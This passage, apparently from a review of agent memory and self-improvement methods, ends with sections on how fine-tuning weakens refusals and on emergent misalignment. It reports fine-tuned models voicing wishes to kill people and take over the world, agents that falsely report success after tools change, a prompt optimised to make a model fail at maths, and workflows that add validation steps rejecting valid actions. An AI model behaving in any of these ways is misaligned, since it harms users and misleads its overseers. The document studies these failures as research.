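On the seven datasets, o4-mini without web search scored slightly higher than DeepResearcher under this judge, but slightly lower on a stricter measure based on shared words. Memento was already well ahead without cases. The last two rows use the same models and tools, so comparing them isolates the effect of memory. Adding cases raised scores by 5.3 to 8.2 points.

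Even that gain is uncertain, because another experiment in the same paper found a smaller one. Zhou and colleagues ran the agent through the seven datasets five times. In the first round it scored 80.5 with the trained retriever, 79.8 with the similarity-based one and 78.7 without cases, so the cases added less than two points. Zhou and colleagues do not explain why the agent without cases scored only 72.2 in the paper's other table. By the fifth round the scores had risen to 85.4, 84.9 and 84.5. They cite this rise as evidence of continual learning, but the agent without cases improved by 5.8 points, while the two with cases improved by only 4.9 and 5.1. Something other than the case bank must have caused most of the rise.

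The results on unfamiliar data are more relevant to over-specialisation. Memento collected cases from four of the datasets and answered questions from the other three, where the cases improved its scores by 4.7 to 9.6 points. All seven datasets contain questions with short answers that an agent can look up, so this is transfer to a new style of question rather than a new kind of work. Training also transferred. *DeepResearcher* used the same four datasets for RL, and on the other three its agent beat a prompted web-search agent built on a model of the same size by 9.3 to 19.2 points. Some of that difference may come from how the two agents search, but the result doesn't support the idea that training helps a model only on its training questions.

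*Memento-Skills*, the successor to Memento, replaces the fixed records with skills that the agent can rewrite. A skill is a folder containing instructions, prompts and code. When the agent fails, a language model reads the full record of the attempt, identifies the skill most responsible and edits its files. If a skill's success rate stays below a threshold, the agent writes a new one. It also generates a test case for each change and undoes the change if the new version fails. A separately trained retriever chooses skills by how likely they are to work rather than how closely their descriptions match the task. Accuracy was 13.7 points higher on GAIA and 20.8 points higher on Humanity's Last Exam than with a version that could read and write memory but not improve its skills in this way. Skills transferred best to new tasks in the same subject areas, so the skill library is also specialised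 to the subjects it was built on.

### ACE: editing a playbook

A playbook states lessons directly, so the model doesn't have to infer them from cases that each describe one event. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) gave a model a document of strategies and code, which it consulted before each problem and revised afterwards without being told whether its answers were right. The most striking result was on Game of 24, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to 24 using four given numbers. GPT-4o discovered early that a short Python program could try every combination. It saved the program and reused it, and its success rate rose from 10 to 99 per cent. With the same instructions but an empty cheatsheet, it reached 19 per cent.

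In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) developed this into ACE, which divides the work among three roles. The Generator attempts a task using the playbook and marks which entries helped or misled it. The Reflector studies the attempt and extracts lessons, over several rounds if necessary. The Curator turns those lessons into new entries, which an ordinary program adds to the playbook. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often it has helped or harmed. ACE makes small additions because a model that rewrites the whole playbook each time can suddenly lose most of its contents.

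If the refund agent paid a forbidden refund, the Reflector would trace the mistake to the missing date check, and the Curator would add one entry about it without changing the others.

The main experiment used AppWorld, in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email and file storage. DeepSeek-V3.1 was used for all three roles, so no stronger model could pass knowledge to a weaker one. The agent's average score rose from 42.4 to 59.4 when the Reflector had correct solutions to the training tasks. The score still reached 57.2 without those solutions, because whether the code ran or crashed provided feedback. Filling the context with worked examples instead raised the score only to 46.0.

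When Zhang and colleagues removed the Reflector and made only one pass through the training tasks, the score was still 55.1, so most of the gain comes from keeping an itemised list of lessons. The method includes a step that compares entries and removes duplicates, but *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) reports that the released code only adds entries and does not prune them effectively. That paper limited ACE to 100 entries in its experiments to stop the playbook from filling the context.

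ACE depends much more on being given correct answers when the task itself doesn't show whether an answer is right. In one test, FiNER, the model labels items in financial reports, and a wrong label causes no error. When ACE updated its playbook without seeing the correct answers, accuracy fell from 70.7 to 67.3 per cent. With the answers, it rose to 76.7 per cent. On a second financial task, which involves calculations, ACE improved accuracy even without the answers. The refund agent's work is probably more like the labelling task, because the reservations system will process a forbidden refund without raising an error.

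### GEPA: rewriting the instructions

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) observe in *GEPA* that RL discards most of the information an attempt produces. If a program fails to compile, the RL algorithm receives only a reward of 0, even though the compiler has printed an explanation of the error. GEPA gives that explanation to a language model and prompts it to improve the agent's instructions.

In each round, GEPA runs a version of the agent on a few training tasks and records its reasoning, its tool calls and any written feedback from the evaluator. A language model reads this record and rewrites one of the agent's prompts. GEPA then runs the new version on the same tasks. If the score improves, GEPA adds the new version to a pool of candidates and tests it on a larger validation set. At the end, it returns the candidate with the highest average score on that set.

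GEPA chooses the next prompt to rewrite at random from the candidates that do best on at least one validation task, leaving out any that another candidate makes redundant. A prompt's chance of being chosen is proportional to the number of tasks on which it leads, so three prompts that lead on six tasks, three tasks and one task have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. Always choosing the prompt with the best average can leave the search stuck with a single strategy. In a test on four tasks, GEPA's method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when the best candidate was always chosen.

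The resulting prompts can be detailed. For a system that answers questions by searching twice, the original prompt only instructed the model to write a second query from the question and a summary of the first result. GEPA's version instructed it to search for what the first search had missed. For example, if the summary gave the population of a small parish but the question was about the whole region, the model should search for the region.

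Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with the RL method GRPO on Qwen3-8B. The first two rows of scores below the heading are for the original model and the model after GRPO.

| | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | AIME 2025 | LiveBench-Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.3 | 36.9 | 35.3 | 80.8 | 27.3 | 48.7 | 45.2 |
| GRPO | 43.3 | 35.9 | 38.7 | 86.7 | 38.0 | 51.3 | 48.9 |
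| GEPA | 62.3 | 38.6 | 52.3 | 91.9 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 54.9 |

HotpotQA and HoVer require the model to combine information from several documents. IFBench tests instruction-following, and PUPA tests whether a system can get help from an outside model without revealing private data. LiveBench-Math and AIME 2025 are mathematics tests. GEPA scored higher than GRPO on five of the six, though only slightly on LiveBench-Math. GRPO scored higher on AIME 2025, by the equivalent of about two of the contest's 30 problems.

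GEPA achieved this with between 1,839 and 7,051 attempts per task, mostly to choose between candidates, while GRPO had 24,000. This is good evidence that GEPA learns more from each attempt, but weaker evidence about how well RL would do with more attempts. GRPO gained only one point on HotpotQA and lost one on IFBench, so it had barely learned those tasks. *DeepResearcher* used 4,096 attempts per training step and was still changing after step 34, or about 139,000 attempts. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that recent RL projects use up to hundreds of thousands. For a developer whose attempts are slow or expensive, 24,000 may already be too many, and then the comparison is the right one. GEPA also received written feedback, while GRPO received only a score.

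Unlike fine-tuned weights, improved prompts can be reused with another model. Prompts that GEPA developed with Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0 to 62.0 without further changes. Prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised it to 65.2.

Instructions can also suppress an ability. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's objective so that it searched for a prompt that described the task correctly but made GPT-5 Mini fail at AIME problems. The prompt it found added irrelevant facts about honey, the Nile and dolphins, and the model's score fell from 76 to 10 per cent. In most responses, the model ended by copying the answer placeholder instead of filling it in.

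### ReasoningBank: learning from failure too

GEPA and ACE can learn from a separate set of training tasks before anyone uses the agent. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) studies a harder situation, in which tasks arrive one at a time, the memory starts empty and nobody tells the agent whether it succeeded.

After each task, a language model judges whether the attempt worked. The agent then writes a few short lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and some advice. It records strategies that worked if the attempt succeeded, or mistakes to avoid if it failed. Before the next task, a similarity search finds the most relevant lessons and adds them to the agent's instructions. The agent adds new lessons to the store without editing or deleting old ones.

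Ouyang and colleagues tested this on WebArena, where an agent completes tasks on working copies of websites such as an online shop and a discussion forum. They compared it with Synapse, which stores whole successful attempts, and Agent Workflow Memory, which extracts routines from them. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model | No memory | Synapse | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
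|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 42.1 | 44.1 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 42.6 | 40.8 | 46.3 |

The gains over agents without memory were 8.3, 7.2 and 4.6 points. On SWE-Bench-Verified, where agents try to fix real software bugs, ReasoningBank raised the two Gemini models' scores by 4.6 and 3.4 points.

An agent can learn from failed attempts, but the benefit depends on how its memory stores them. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 39.0 per cent without memory, 46.5 per cent with lessons from successes alone and 49.7 per cent with lessons from both successes and failures. Adding failed attempts to Agent Workflow Memory lowered its score from 44.4 to 42.2. This may be because a routine copied from a failed attempt repeats the mistake, whereas a written lesson can label it as a mistake.

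The judge was right about only 72.7 per cent of the shopping attempts, so many of the lessons were based on wrong verdicts. To test the effect, Ouyang and colleagues replaced the judge with simulated ones of known accuracy. Success rates were similar with judges that were 70 to 90 per cent accurate, and highest with a perfect judge. ACE's loss on financial labels suggests that this tolerance of errors may not extend to other tasks. A lesson based on a wrong label is usually wrong, whereas a misjudged attempt on a shopping site may still yield sound advice about where to find an order.

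Ouyang and colleagues also argue that their lessons transfer better than earlier kinds of memory, citing the WebArena tasks that span several websites. With ReasoningBank, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed one more of these 29 tasks than it did without memory, Pro two more and Claude one more. Mind2Web, a larger test, gives better support. On websites from unfamiliar domains, the share of individual steps that Gemini 2.5 Flash got right rose from 31.9 to 36.6 per cent, but it completed only 1.6 per cent of whole tasks without an error, compared with 1.0 per cent without memory.

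### What stored text cannot add

Zhou and colleagues' formula for Memento implies a limit on what retrieval can achieve. The agent's probability of taking the right action is a weighted average over cases, and an average cannot exceed its largest member:

π(a | s, M) ≤ the highest p_LLM(a | s, c) for any case c in M

In the refund example, the most helpful stored case gives the model a 90 per cent chance of handling the customer correctly, so even a perfect retriever cannot take the agent beyond 90 per cent. Adding a better case to the store, or having the model read several cases together, could raise that limit. But if no text in the store enables the model to do the task, better retrieval will not help.

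In systems that learn from their own attempts, the model also has to write the text it stores. Suzgun and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini gained little from its cheatsheet because it seldom solved the harder problems and so filled the document with flawed or incomplete strategies. It was also poor at improving what it had stored. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model, improved only from 12 to 14 per cent on Game of 24 because it kept doing the arithmetic itself and never settled on the program that had worked well for GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ACE also depends on the model's ability, since its playbook will lack useful lessons if no model can extract them from the task.

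Missing information is easier to supply. A model that was not trained on the airline's refund policy can follow it when the policy is in its context. Similarly, the base model in the self-distillation experiments could answer questions about recent disasters when given the right article. A tool can also sometimes make up for a missing skill. In Game of 24, GPT-4o learned to use a program for the arithmetic. It could already write such programs, and its mental arithmetic did not improve.

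Skills that take practice are harder to convey in text. In Wang and colleagues' biology experiment, for example, putting solved problems in the context helped far less than fine-tuning. GRPO's win on AIME 2025 may be another example, since advice about how to approach a problem does little for a model that makes mistakes in carrying out the steps. However, the margin was only two problems, which is too small to settle it. Much of a memory system's performance therefore comes from the models inside it. When Zhou and colleagues ran Memento with Qwen3-32B as the planner and o4-mini as the executor, its single-attempt score on GAIA was 53.9 per cent, 17 points lower than with GPT-4.1 and o3.

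## Can an agent with fixed weights still forget or over-specialise?

If an agent's weights are fixed, removing its memory restores the base model exactly. But a developer who keeps a copy of the original weights can undo fine-tuning just as completely, and either way the agent loses what it learned.

While its memory is attached, an agent can do worse than the base model. Suppose the refund agent handles 40 per cent of cases correctly without a memory and 70 per cent with one. Its success rate drifts back towards 40 per cent if useful records stop reaching the model, and can fall below that if misleading records reach it. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, an agent that saves everything picks up new facts quickly but fills its store with duplicates and contradictions, which interfere with each other when it searches the store and assembles its context.

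### Useful entries that stop reaching the model

A store of limited size has to delete old entries to make room for new ones. Yu and colleagues tested this with a bank of at most 30 written skills for solving mathematics problems. The agent built up the bank on algebra, then geometry, then number theory. Whenever the bank was full, the system deleted the least-used skill. Searches came to return mostly skills for the newest subject, so older ones went unused and were deleted. With GPT-4o mini, algebra scores declined over the sequence. A second version merged related skills before adding new ones and protected older skills that had often been useful. It ended 1.8 points higher on algebra than the first version with GPT-4o mini and 1.6 points higher with GPT-5 nano.

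The same two models also kept a document of strategy notes, which they built up on three subjects, including prealgebra, and kept editing while they solved geometry problems. Average accuracy on the earlier subjects fell from 83.9 to 81.6 per cent. When the system protected notes that the model had repeatedly judged helpful, accuracy fell only to 83.3 per cent. The paper reports these losses as 2.3 and 0.7 points. These effects are small. In a test of 200 problems, 2.3 points is fewer than five problems, and all the runs used one random seed. The comparison also omits the models' scores without notes, so the loss may have been only part of what the notes had added.

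A stored entry is useless if it doesn't reach the agent's context. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent tested on Continual-ARC, a benchmark in which puzzles recur and the agent should improve through experience. The agent had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle, but its software picked only six entries, before it had seen the task. The right rule reached the context on 40 of the 154 occasions when it was available.

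New information can crowd out old information in the same way. *Recall or Recheck?* (2026) tested phone agents that could search both a memory and the phone's apps. Adding recent records to the memory raised success on tasks about the current situation and lowered it on tasks about the past. These changes largely cancelled out, so overall success changed by less than three points. Two of the strongest agents searched their memory on nearly every task about the past, so their failures came mainly from incomplete search results.

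Some agents rewrite one short summary at every step instead of keeping a growing store of memories. *AMBER* (2026) tested whether error messages stay in such a summary after a web agent tries an invalid action. The message was still in memory in 7.5 per cent of runs after three steps, and in 0.8 per cent after five. After a first rejection, these agents repeated the rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for an agent that only added to its memory.

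### Rules that go out of date

Keeping every entry causes problems when the facts change. If the airline extends its cancellation limit from 24 to 48 hours, a stored refusal of a customer who cancelled after 30 hours becomes a bad example. A similarity search keeps returning it because it still resembles new requests. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found that agents which retrieved an old and a new value together sometimes averaged them, sometimes asked the user, and sometimes chose the old one, because nothing in the records showed which was current. For facts that change often, it provisionally recommends memories that overwrite their contents.

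Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, give a condition under which outdated entries make a memory worse than none. Let ξ be the probability that a search returns the outdated entry, η the probability that the agent then follows it, and b the improvement that comes from entries that are still correct. The memory does net harm if

ξ × η > b

If a search returns the 24-hour rule 60 per cent of the time and the agent follows it in half of those cases, the rule adds 30 percentage points to the error rate. If the rest of the memory removes only 20 points, the agent would do better with no memory.

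In the main test, an agent chose a tool for each of a series of tasks, and at one stage the tool that worked changed without notice. After the change, an agent that kept every memory entry active succeeded on 21.0 per cent of tasks, compared with 30.9 per cent for an agent with no memory and 95.0 per cent for TEPA, which withdraws an entry once recent results contradict it. Overwriting the old entry with the latest success did no better than keeping every entry, because the agent kept following the old entry and failing, and so seldom had a new success to store.

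A fixed program rather than a language model made the choices in that experiment, so the scores describe an agent that reliably follows its memory, which real agents may not do. When Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues had a language model answer questions about facts that had been updated, it scored 58.3 per cent with every version in the store, and 89.0 per cent either with TEPA or with only the latest value kept. On questions that required combining several facts, it scored 4.0 per cent with TEPA. In another test, the fixed program dealt with users' changing preferences. Its success rate after the change was 13.8 per cent when it kept everything and 83.7 per cent with no memory. Even the best version of TEPA did no better overall than no memory.

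Past success can also make an agent less reliable. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested six models on tools that changed without notice. Agents that had already used a tool successfully stopped checking its results, so they failed but reported success after the change. When the documentation was incomplete, they did worse than agents that had never used the tool. Hand-written histories and complete documentation both hid the problem, which suggests that evaluations using either will miss it.

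The obvious remedy is to have a model find and correct the outdated entry. *StaleBench* (2026) tested a system in which GLM-4.6 compared each new fact with the five most similar entries and decided what to rewrite or delete. The system answered 98.0 per cent of questions correctly when names were written out in full, but only 81.3 per cent when new facts used shortened names, because the search often missed the entry that needed correcting. A refund agent could have the same problem if its old records use "basic economy" and a new policy notice uses "light fare".

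### Lessons that were wrong from the start

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, agents tend to produce something much like the stored output. An agent can therefore repeat an error from a stored record, and it may store the new attempt as another record.

*Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested two existing memory systems. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol worked through 450 software tasks with either ReasoningBank or Agent Workflow Memory. At intervals, the researchers retested it on the first 50 tasks and tested it on 50 others that it never learned from. Both memory systems helped at first, but later the agent did worse with either one than with no memory. This happened on both sets of tasks, and sooner on the unseen ones.

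After 400 tasks, Agent Workflow Memory held 270 entries and ReasoningBank 665, while the researchers' own system, Hippo, held 83. Hippo attempts each learning task eight times and compares the successful attempts with the failed ones. It records a lesson and the conditions under which it applies, then replaces any similar entries that the new lesson supersedes. After the 400 tasks, the agent with Hippo solved 86 per cent of the old tasks and 82 per cent of the unseen ones, 24 and 22 points more than with the better of the other two memories. A version of Hippo that only added entries scored 14 and 16 points lower than the full version but still beat the other two, so better lessons and the removal of old ones both seem to have helped. The experiment used a single order of tasks, and in a set of 50, each task is worth two points.

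Song and colleagues suggest that newer entries displaced useful ones in the memory search and that the agent kept retrieving flawed lessons, but they don't separate the two causes. They trace some of the flawed lessons to errors in automatic marking. On the WebArena website tasks, an agent that gives up a search may answer "N/A", which the automatic marking sometimes counts as correct. If the memory relies on that mark, it stores the abandoned search as a good example. When Hippo used the marks alone, without a separate check of the agent's reasoning, success fell by 1.8 to 8.5 per cent, depending on the website. The largest fall was on the map site, where these accidental successes were most common.

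Changes that each look sensible can also do harm together. Yu and colleagues let a language model rewrite an agent's workflow, meaning its prompts and the order of its steps, after failures on complex customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. The workflow accumulated validation steps, which sometimes rejected unusual but valid actions or ended conversations that the agent could have saved. With GPT-5.1, the finished workflow completed 41.8 per cent of simple tasks and 23.9 per cent of complex ones. A second workflow, which the rewriting model had to keep close to the aims and rules of the original, completed 52.8 per cent of simple tasks and 33.4 per cent of complex ones.

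These figures compare two finished workflows, so they don't measure how much either had lost since the start. They also come from only 68 simple tasks, and the difference between the workflows is eight tasks.

### Lessons that the model ignores

A stored lesson can help or harm only if it changes what the model does. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether stored content has this effect by altering the contents of four memory systems, including Dynamic Cheatsheet and ReasoningBank. Performance dropped sharply on most tests when they emptied the records of past attempts or replaced them with records of unrelated tasks. It usually changed very little when they replaced the written lessons with irrelevant advice or with strings such as "%$#&".

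ReasoningBank stores only written lessons, so the model had no full records to rely on instead. Removing the lessons lowered the scores, but replacing them with nonsense made little difference and sometimes raised the scores slightly. Part of the benefit may therefore come from having a block of advice in the prompt, whatever the advice is. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in small and large models. They attribute it to vague lessons, a tendency to favour the immediate situation over retrieved text, and tasks that the model can already do from its training.

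Even if models often ignore written lessons, bad lessons can still do harm. Wrong labels made ACE's playbook harmful on financial data, and in one of Song and colleagues' experiments, an agent with a badly maintained memory store scored almost ten points lower than one with no memory.

The specificity of the lessons may explain some of the difference. In one WebArena task, the agent had to add people to a software project, but it kept clicking a link marked "Invite team members and collaborators" that led only to documentation. Hippo recorded that the link was the wrong one and described how to confirm that the new members appeared in the list. On each of four similar tasks, the agent succeeded in all eight attempts with this lesson and in none without a memory. However, much of the lesson would be useless on a website without that link.

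### Gains that stay close to home

In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of over-specialisation with EvoPathBench, a set of 1,800 sequences of trading tasks. The tasks cover six kinds of market condition, such as steady trends and sudden jumps, and combine real cryptocurrency prices with generated ones. The model's weights stayed fixed while the agent updated its notes or skills after each of five episodes. Before the first episode and after every update, they froze a copy of the memory and tested it on tasks the agent could not learn from.

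The table shows results after five episodes in one kind of market. Zero is the score of the same model with no memory. The tests under changed conditions altered how the agent saw the market or which opponents it traded against. The last column gives the effect of the stored text, measured by switching it off at test time.

| Method | Similar tasks | Changed conditions | Effect of stored text |
|---|---|---|---|
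| Recent history pasted in | 0.540 | −0.061 | 0.160 |
| Summaries of episodes | 0.169 | 0.162 | 0.015 |
| Rules from single episodes | −0.460 | −0.166 | −0.208 |
| Rules confirmed by several episodes | −0.036 | 0.062 | 0.127 |
| SkillOpt | 0.763 | −0.273 | −0.032 |
| SkillBoost | 1.597 | 0.537 | 1.238 |
| SkillX | 0.252 | −0.091 | 0.089 |
| Trace2Skill | 0.822 | 0.293 | 0.450 |
| SkillGrad | 0.555 | −0.383 | 0.005 |

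All seven methods that helped on similar tasks helped less when conditions changed, and four of them then made the agent perform worse than it did with no memory. SkillBoost did best in both settings, but it is the researchers' own method.

A memory can over-fit without gradient updates, because the system selects which text to keep. When Lin and colleagues had a system propose four versions of a skill at each update instead of one, its score rose by 0.186 on similar tasks but fell by 1.463 under changed conditions. The tests used to choose between versions agreed with the results on unseen tasks only about 56 per cent of the time. Stricter acceptance rules cut the share of harmful updates from 12.4 to 6.2 per cent, mostly because the system accepted fewer updates. Under these rules, it also passed over a better version 16.5 per cent of the time.

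To test forgetting, the researchers gave the agent two episodes in one kind of market and three in others, then returned it to the first. They report that the losses were concentrated in a minority of sequences. With SkillOpt, for example, the score fell in 20.8 per cent of cases, but by an average of 12.7 in the worst tenth. The agent with no memory had nothing to forget, yet its score fell in 23.6 per cent of cases, and by 7.5 in the worst tenth. A model's trading varies from one run to the next, and this measure counts only falls, so ordinary variation can look like forgetting.

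In both agents, the worst tenth of cases accounts for four-fifths or more of the total loss, so the concentration reflects trading more than memory. The share is approximate because some of the published averages do not quite agree. Of the nine methods, only SkillOpt had a larger average loss than the agent with no memory. EvoPathBench is therefore good evidence of over-specialisation but much weaker evidence of forgetting.

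No method reliably got the agent to revise an outdated rule. The agent spent three episodes learning a relation in the market. The relation then changed, and the agent had two episodes to adjust. Some methods improved, but no improvement was statistically significant after Lin and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. With only two episodes of contrary evidence, a cautious agent might reasonably have kept its old rule.

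EvoPathBench also compares stored skills with supervised fine-tuning. Qwen3.8-Max wrote skills based on its own trading experience, and the researchers gave these skills as text to smaller models with fixed weights. They also fine-tuned copies of the smaller models on Qwen3.8-Max's attempts. The table shows each model's improvement over its own starting point.

| Method | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.8-27B |
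|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +0.14 | +0.11 | +2.19 |
| SkillBoost text | +0.27 | +0.03 | +1.96 |
| SkillOpt text | +0.19 | −0.02 | +0.46 |

The best text came close to SFT on the largest of the three models and beat it on the smallest. The comparison covers only overall trading scores, so it doesn't show which approach lost more under changed conditions, or whether the fine-tuned models got worse at anything besides trading.

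How much a memory appears to help also depends on how closely later tasks repeat earlier ones. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary sequences of coding, online research and reasoning tasks with sequences built so that later tasks could reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. On the ordinary sequences and on held-out tasks, memory often brought little improvement and sometimes made the agent worse. An airline may see larger gains because refund requests are so similar, but those gains may not last if it gives the agent a different job.

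### Revising notes between tasks

Anthropic's post *The components of agent memory* (2026) points out that an agent has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. Anthropic tested how well its Claude models make that choice by having them play the video game Pokémon Red. A Chinese news report, 杨's *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (2026), describes the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 413 files in 10,000 steps, recording battles, items and characters indiscriminately. Many of the notes soon went out of date, the model later spent much of its effort searching them, and it won one of the game's badges. Claude Fable 5 kept only plans, strategies and rules that it had tested, and won four badges. It ended with nine files according to 杨, or ten according to Lorica.

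Fable 5 is also a far more capable model, so the comparison cannot show how much of its progress came from better notes. Another result gives clearer evidence about selection. Memory helped less when the researchers required models to record only their failures than when the models used their own judgement about what to record.

Anthropic addresses bad notes with a process it calls dreaming, in which the agent rereads its logs while idle and corrects or reorganises what it has stored. In the Pokémon game, Claude had noted a building's position wrongly and repeatedly fell into the same trap as a result. While dreaming, it compared the note with the original log and corrected it, and then got past that part of the game. A Korean summary, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), also reports a test on company documents. Claude Opus 5 met 61 per cent of the marking criteria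 with a linked wiki and search, and 53 per cent with search alone. That test had only 25 questions, and the wiki brought no clear benefit on another task where one document usually held the answer.

Kumar (2026), in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, reports that with strong models, dreaming added no benefit when the agent could search its own logs. Kumar argues that any summary discards details before anyone knows which will matter, whereas an agent can search the full log once it has the question. Kumar writes for Hatchery, a vendor that proposes a memory design built around such logs, so the company has an interest in this result. The Pokémon example does not contradict the result, because it describes a corrected note replacing a wrong one and does not include searching the log as an alternative.

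Revising an agent's memory can also make the agent perform worse, even though its weights don't change. Song and colleagues compared several ways to update the same kind of lessons on WebArena. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 64.2 per cent of tasks with no memory, 70.1 per cent when the system only added lessons, and 72.9 per cent when it could also delete lessons and replace them with better ones. When the system could freely edit and merge existing lessons, repeated rewriting lowered the success rate to 54.6 per cent, which is worse than having no memory.

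### What the airline can undo

An employee who suspects a problem in the refund agent's memory can read it, and TEPA makes this easier by storing counts of the results that supported and contradicted each entry. The employee can also switch the memory off and rerun the same cases, as Lin and colleagues did. They found that SkillOpt's stored skills had almost no overall effect on the held-out tasks, although the agent's score on similar tasks had risen. The airline can switch off a LoRA in the same way, but only as a whole, whereas it can delete one misleading refund record from a case bank and keep the other 5,000.

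A system can restore a lost entry only if it has kept a copy. *MoM* (2026) points out that a memory which overwrites its contents cannot recover from a wrong change, so it keeps replaced entries to let the system reopen an earlier decision. TEPA moves withdrawn entries to an archive, where an auditor can still retrieve them but the agent no longer does, and restores an entry if the old rule becomes true again. Kumar and Anthropic disagree about dreaming, but both approaches depend on the original log. Claude could correct its note about the building only because the log still recorded what had happened.

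Databases have kept old versions of records for decades, but *MoM* explains why the technique doesn't transfer perfectly to agents. A database update specifies exactly which record it replaces, whereas an agent has to infer this from language and may get it wrong, as happened with the shortened names in *StaleBench*. The model that writes the entries makes mistakes, and the model that reads them has room for only a few entries.

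Reading an entry also doesn't show whether the agent acts on it. Zhao and colleagues could establish that only by changing the text and watching what happened, and an auditor would have to do the same. Few developers have tools for this. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites Ding and colleagues' survey of 435 papers, which found that research concentrates more on collecting and retrieving information than on governing, recovering or discarding it.

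Deleting a bad entry may not remove its effects either. If the refund agent has copied a mistaken refund in ten later cases and stored each as a success, the mistake remains in those ten records after the original is deleted. The airline can find them only if each record lists the earlier records the agent read before acting.

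## What happens to safety training under each approach?

Before releasing a model, developers usually train it to refuse harmful requests, take care with risky actions and tell the truth. Adapting the agent to a new task can weaken any of these behaviours without lowering its score on that task. The refund agent might apply the 24-hour rule perfectly and still help a caller get into someone else's booking, cancel a reservation without checking which one the customer meant, or say that no refund is available when one is.

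### Refusals after harmless training

The early evidence on refusals comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 requests that the developers' usage policies prohibit, and GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 5 for harm. After one pass through the Alpaca dataset, the share of replies with the worst rating rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama-2-7b-Chat. A second dataset, Dolly, had a similar but smaller effect.

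Qi and colleagues suggest that the models either forgot their safety training or became more helpful at its expense. Mixing refusals into the Alpaca data only partly restored safety. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 21.8 per cent with 250 refusals and 22.1 per cent with 1,000. Replay worked much better in Ma and colleagues' experiments, but they replayed prompts that the model had already answered correctly. Qi and colleagues took their refusals from another dataset, and the model had originally learned to refuse through reinforcement learning from human feedback, not by copying examples.

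Those models are now old, and specialised training does not always weaken refusals. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) reports weakened safety in models specialised for code and mathematics, while a medical model remained well aligned. The three models have different developers, so their subjects may not explain the difference. Gan and colleagues made the two less safe models safer without retraining by adjusting their internal activity during text generation, using a direction taken from a safer model.

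### Emergent misalignment

A model with weakened refusals does harm mainly when someone asks for it. Emergent misalignment is broader: training on one narrow kind of bad conduct makes a model behave badly in response to ordinary questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with undisclosed security flaws. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), the model's answers on subjects unrelated to code then expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world. Models trained on the same flawed code seemed unaffected when the requests in the training examples gave a legitimate purpose for it, such as teaching, which suggests that the intention implied by the examples mattered more than the code.

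One explanation is that the base model can already play many characters, or personas, and that the training strengthens a bad one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested this by identifying a small set of directions in the model's internal activity and removing them throughout fine-tuning. With them removed, 0.0 per cent of answers were misaligned, compared with 27.7 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. Adding the same directions to the original model produced misaligned answers without any training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. These results suggest that the training draws on something already in the model. However, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026),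 in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that rival explanations rest on different models and data, so the existing evidence cannot show which is right.

Researchers also disagree about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, became more misaligned than their controls in each of two training runs, and three more did so in one run. The misalignment appeared late, after the models had mostly learned the task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided a detectable effect while keeping at least 90 per cent of the new skill.

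Early stopping is a limited safeguard. Schreiber and Goldstein chose the latest checkpoint with no statistically significant difference from the control, but the test could have missed a small difference. Under adversarial prompts, one early-stopped model behaved much like the fully trained version. Zhang and colleagues tried several learning schedules and found no strong run that was better aligned at an equal or lower training loss. The two findings are compatible if early stopping works by leaving the training loss somewhat higher.

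Domingues and colleagues trained eight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 13 datasets, most of which contained bad advice or other bad conduct, and tested them on 3,202 items outside the training subject. For each of eight kinds of misconduct they calculated

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

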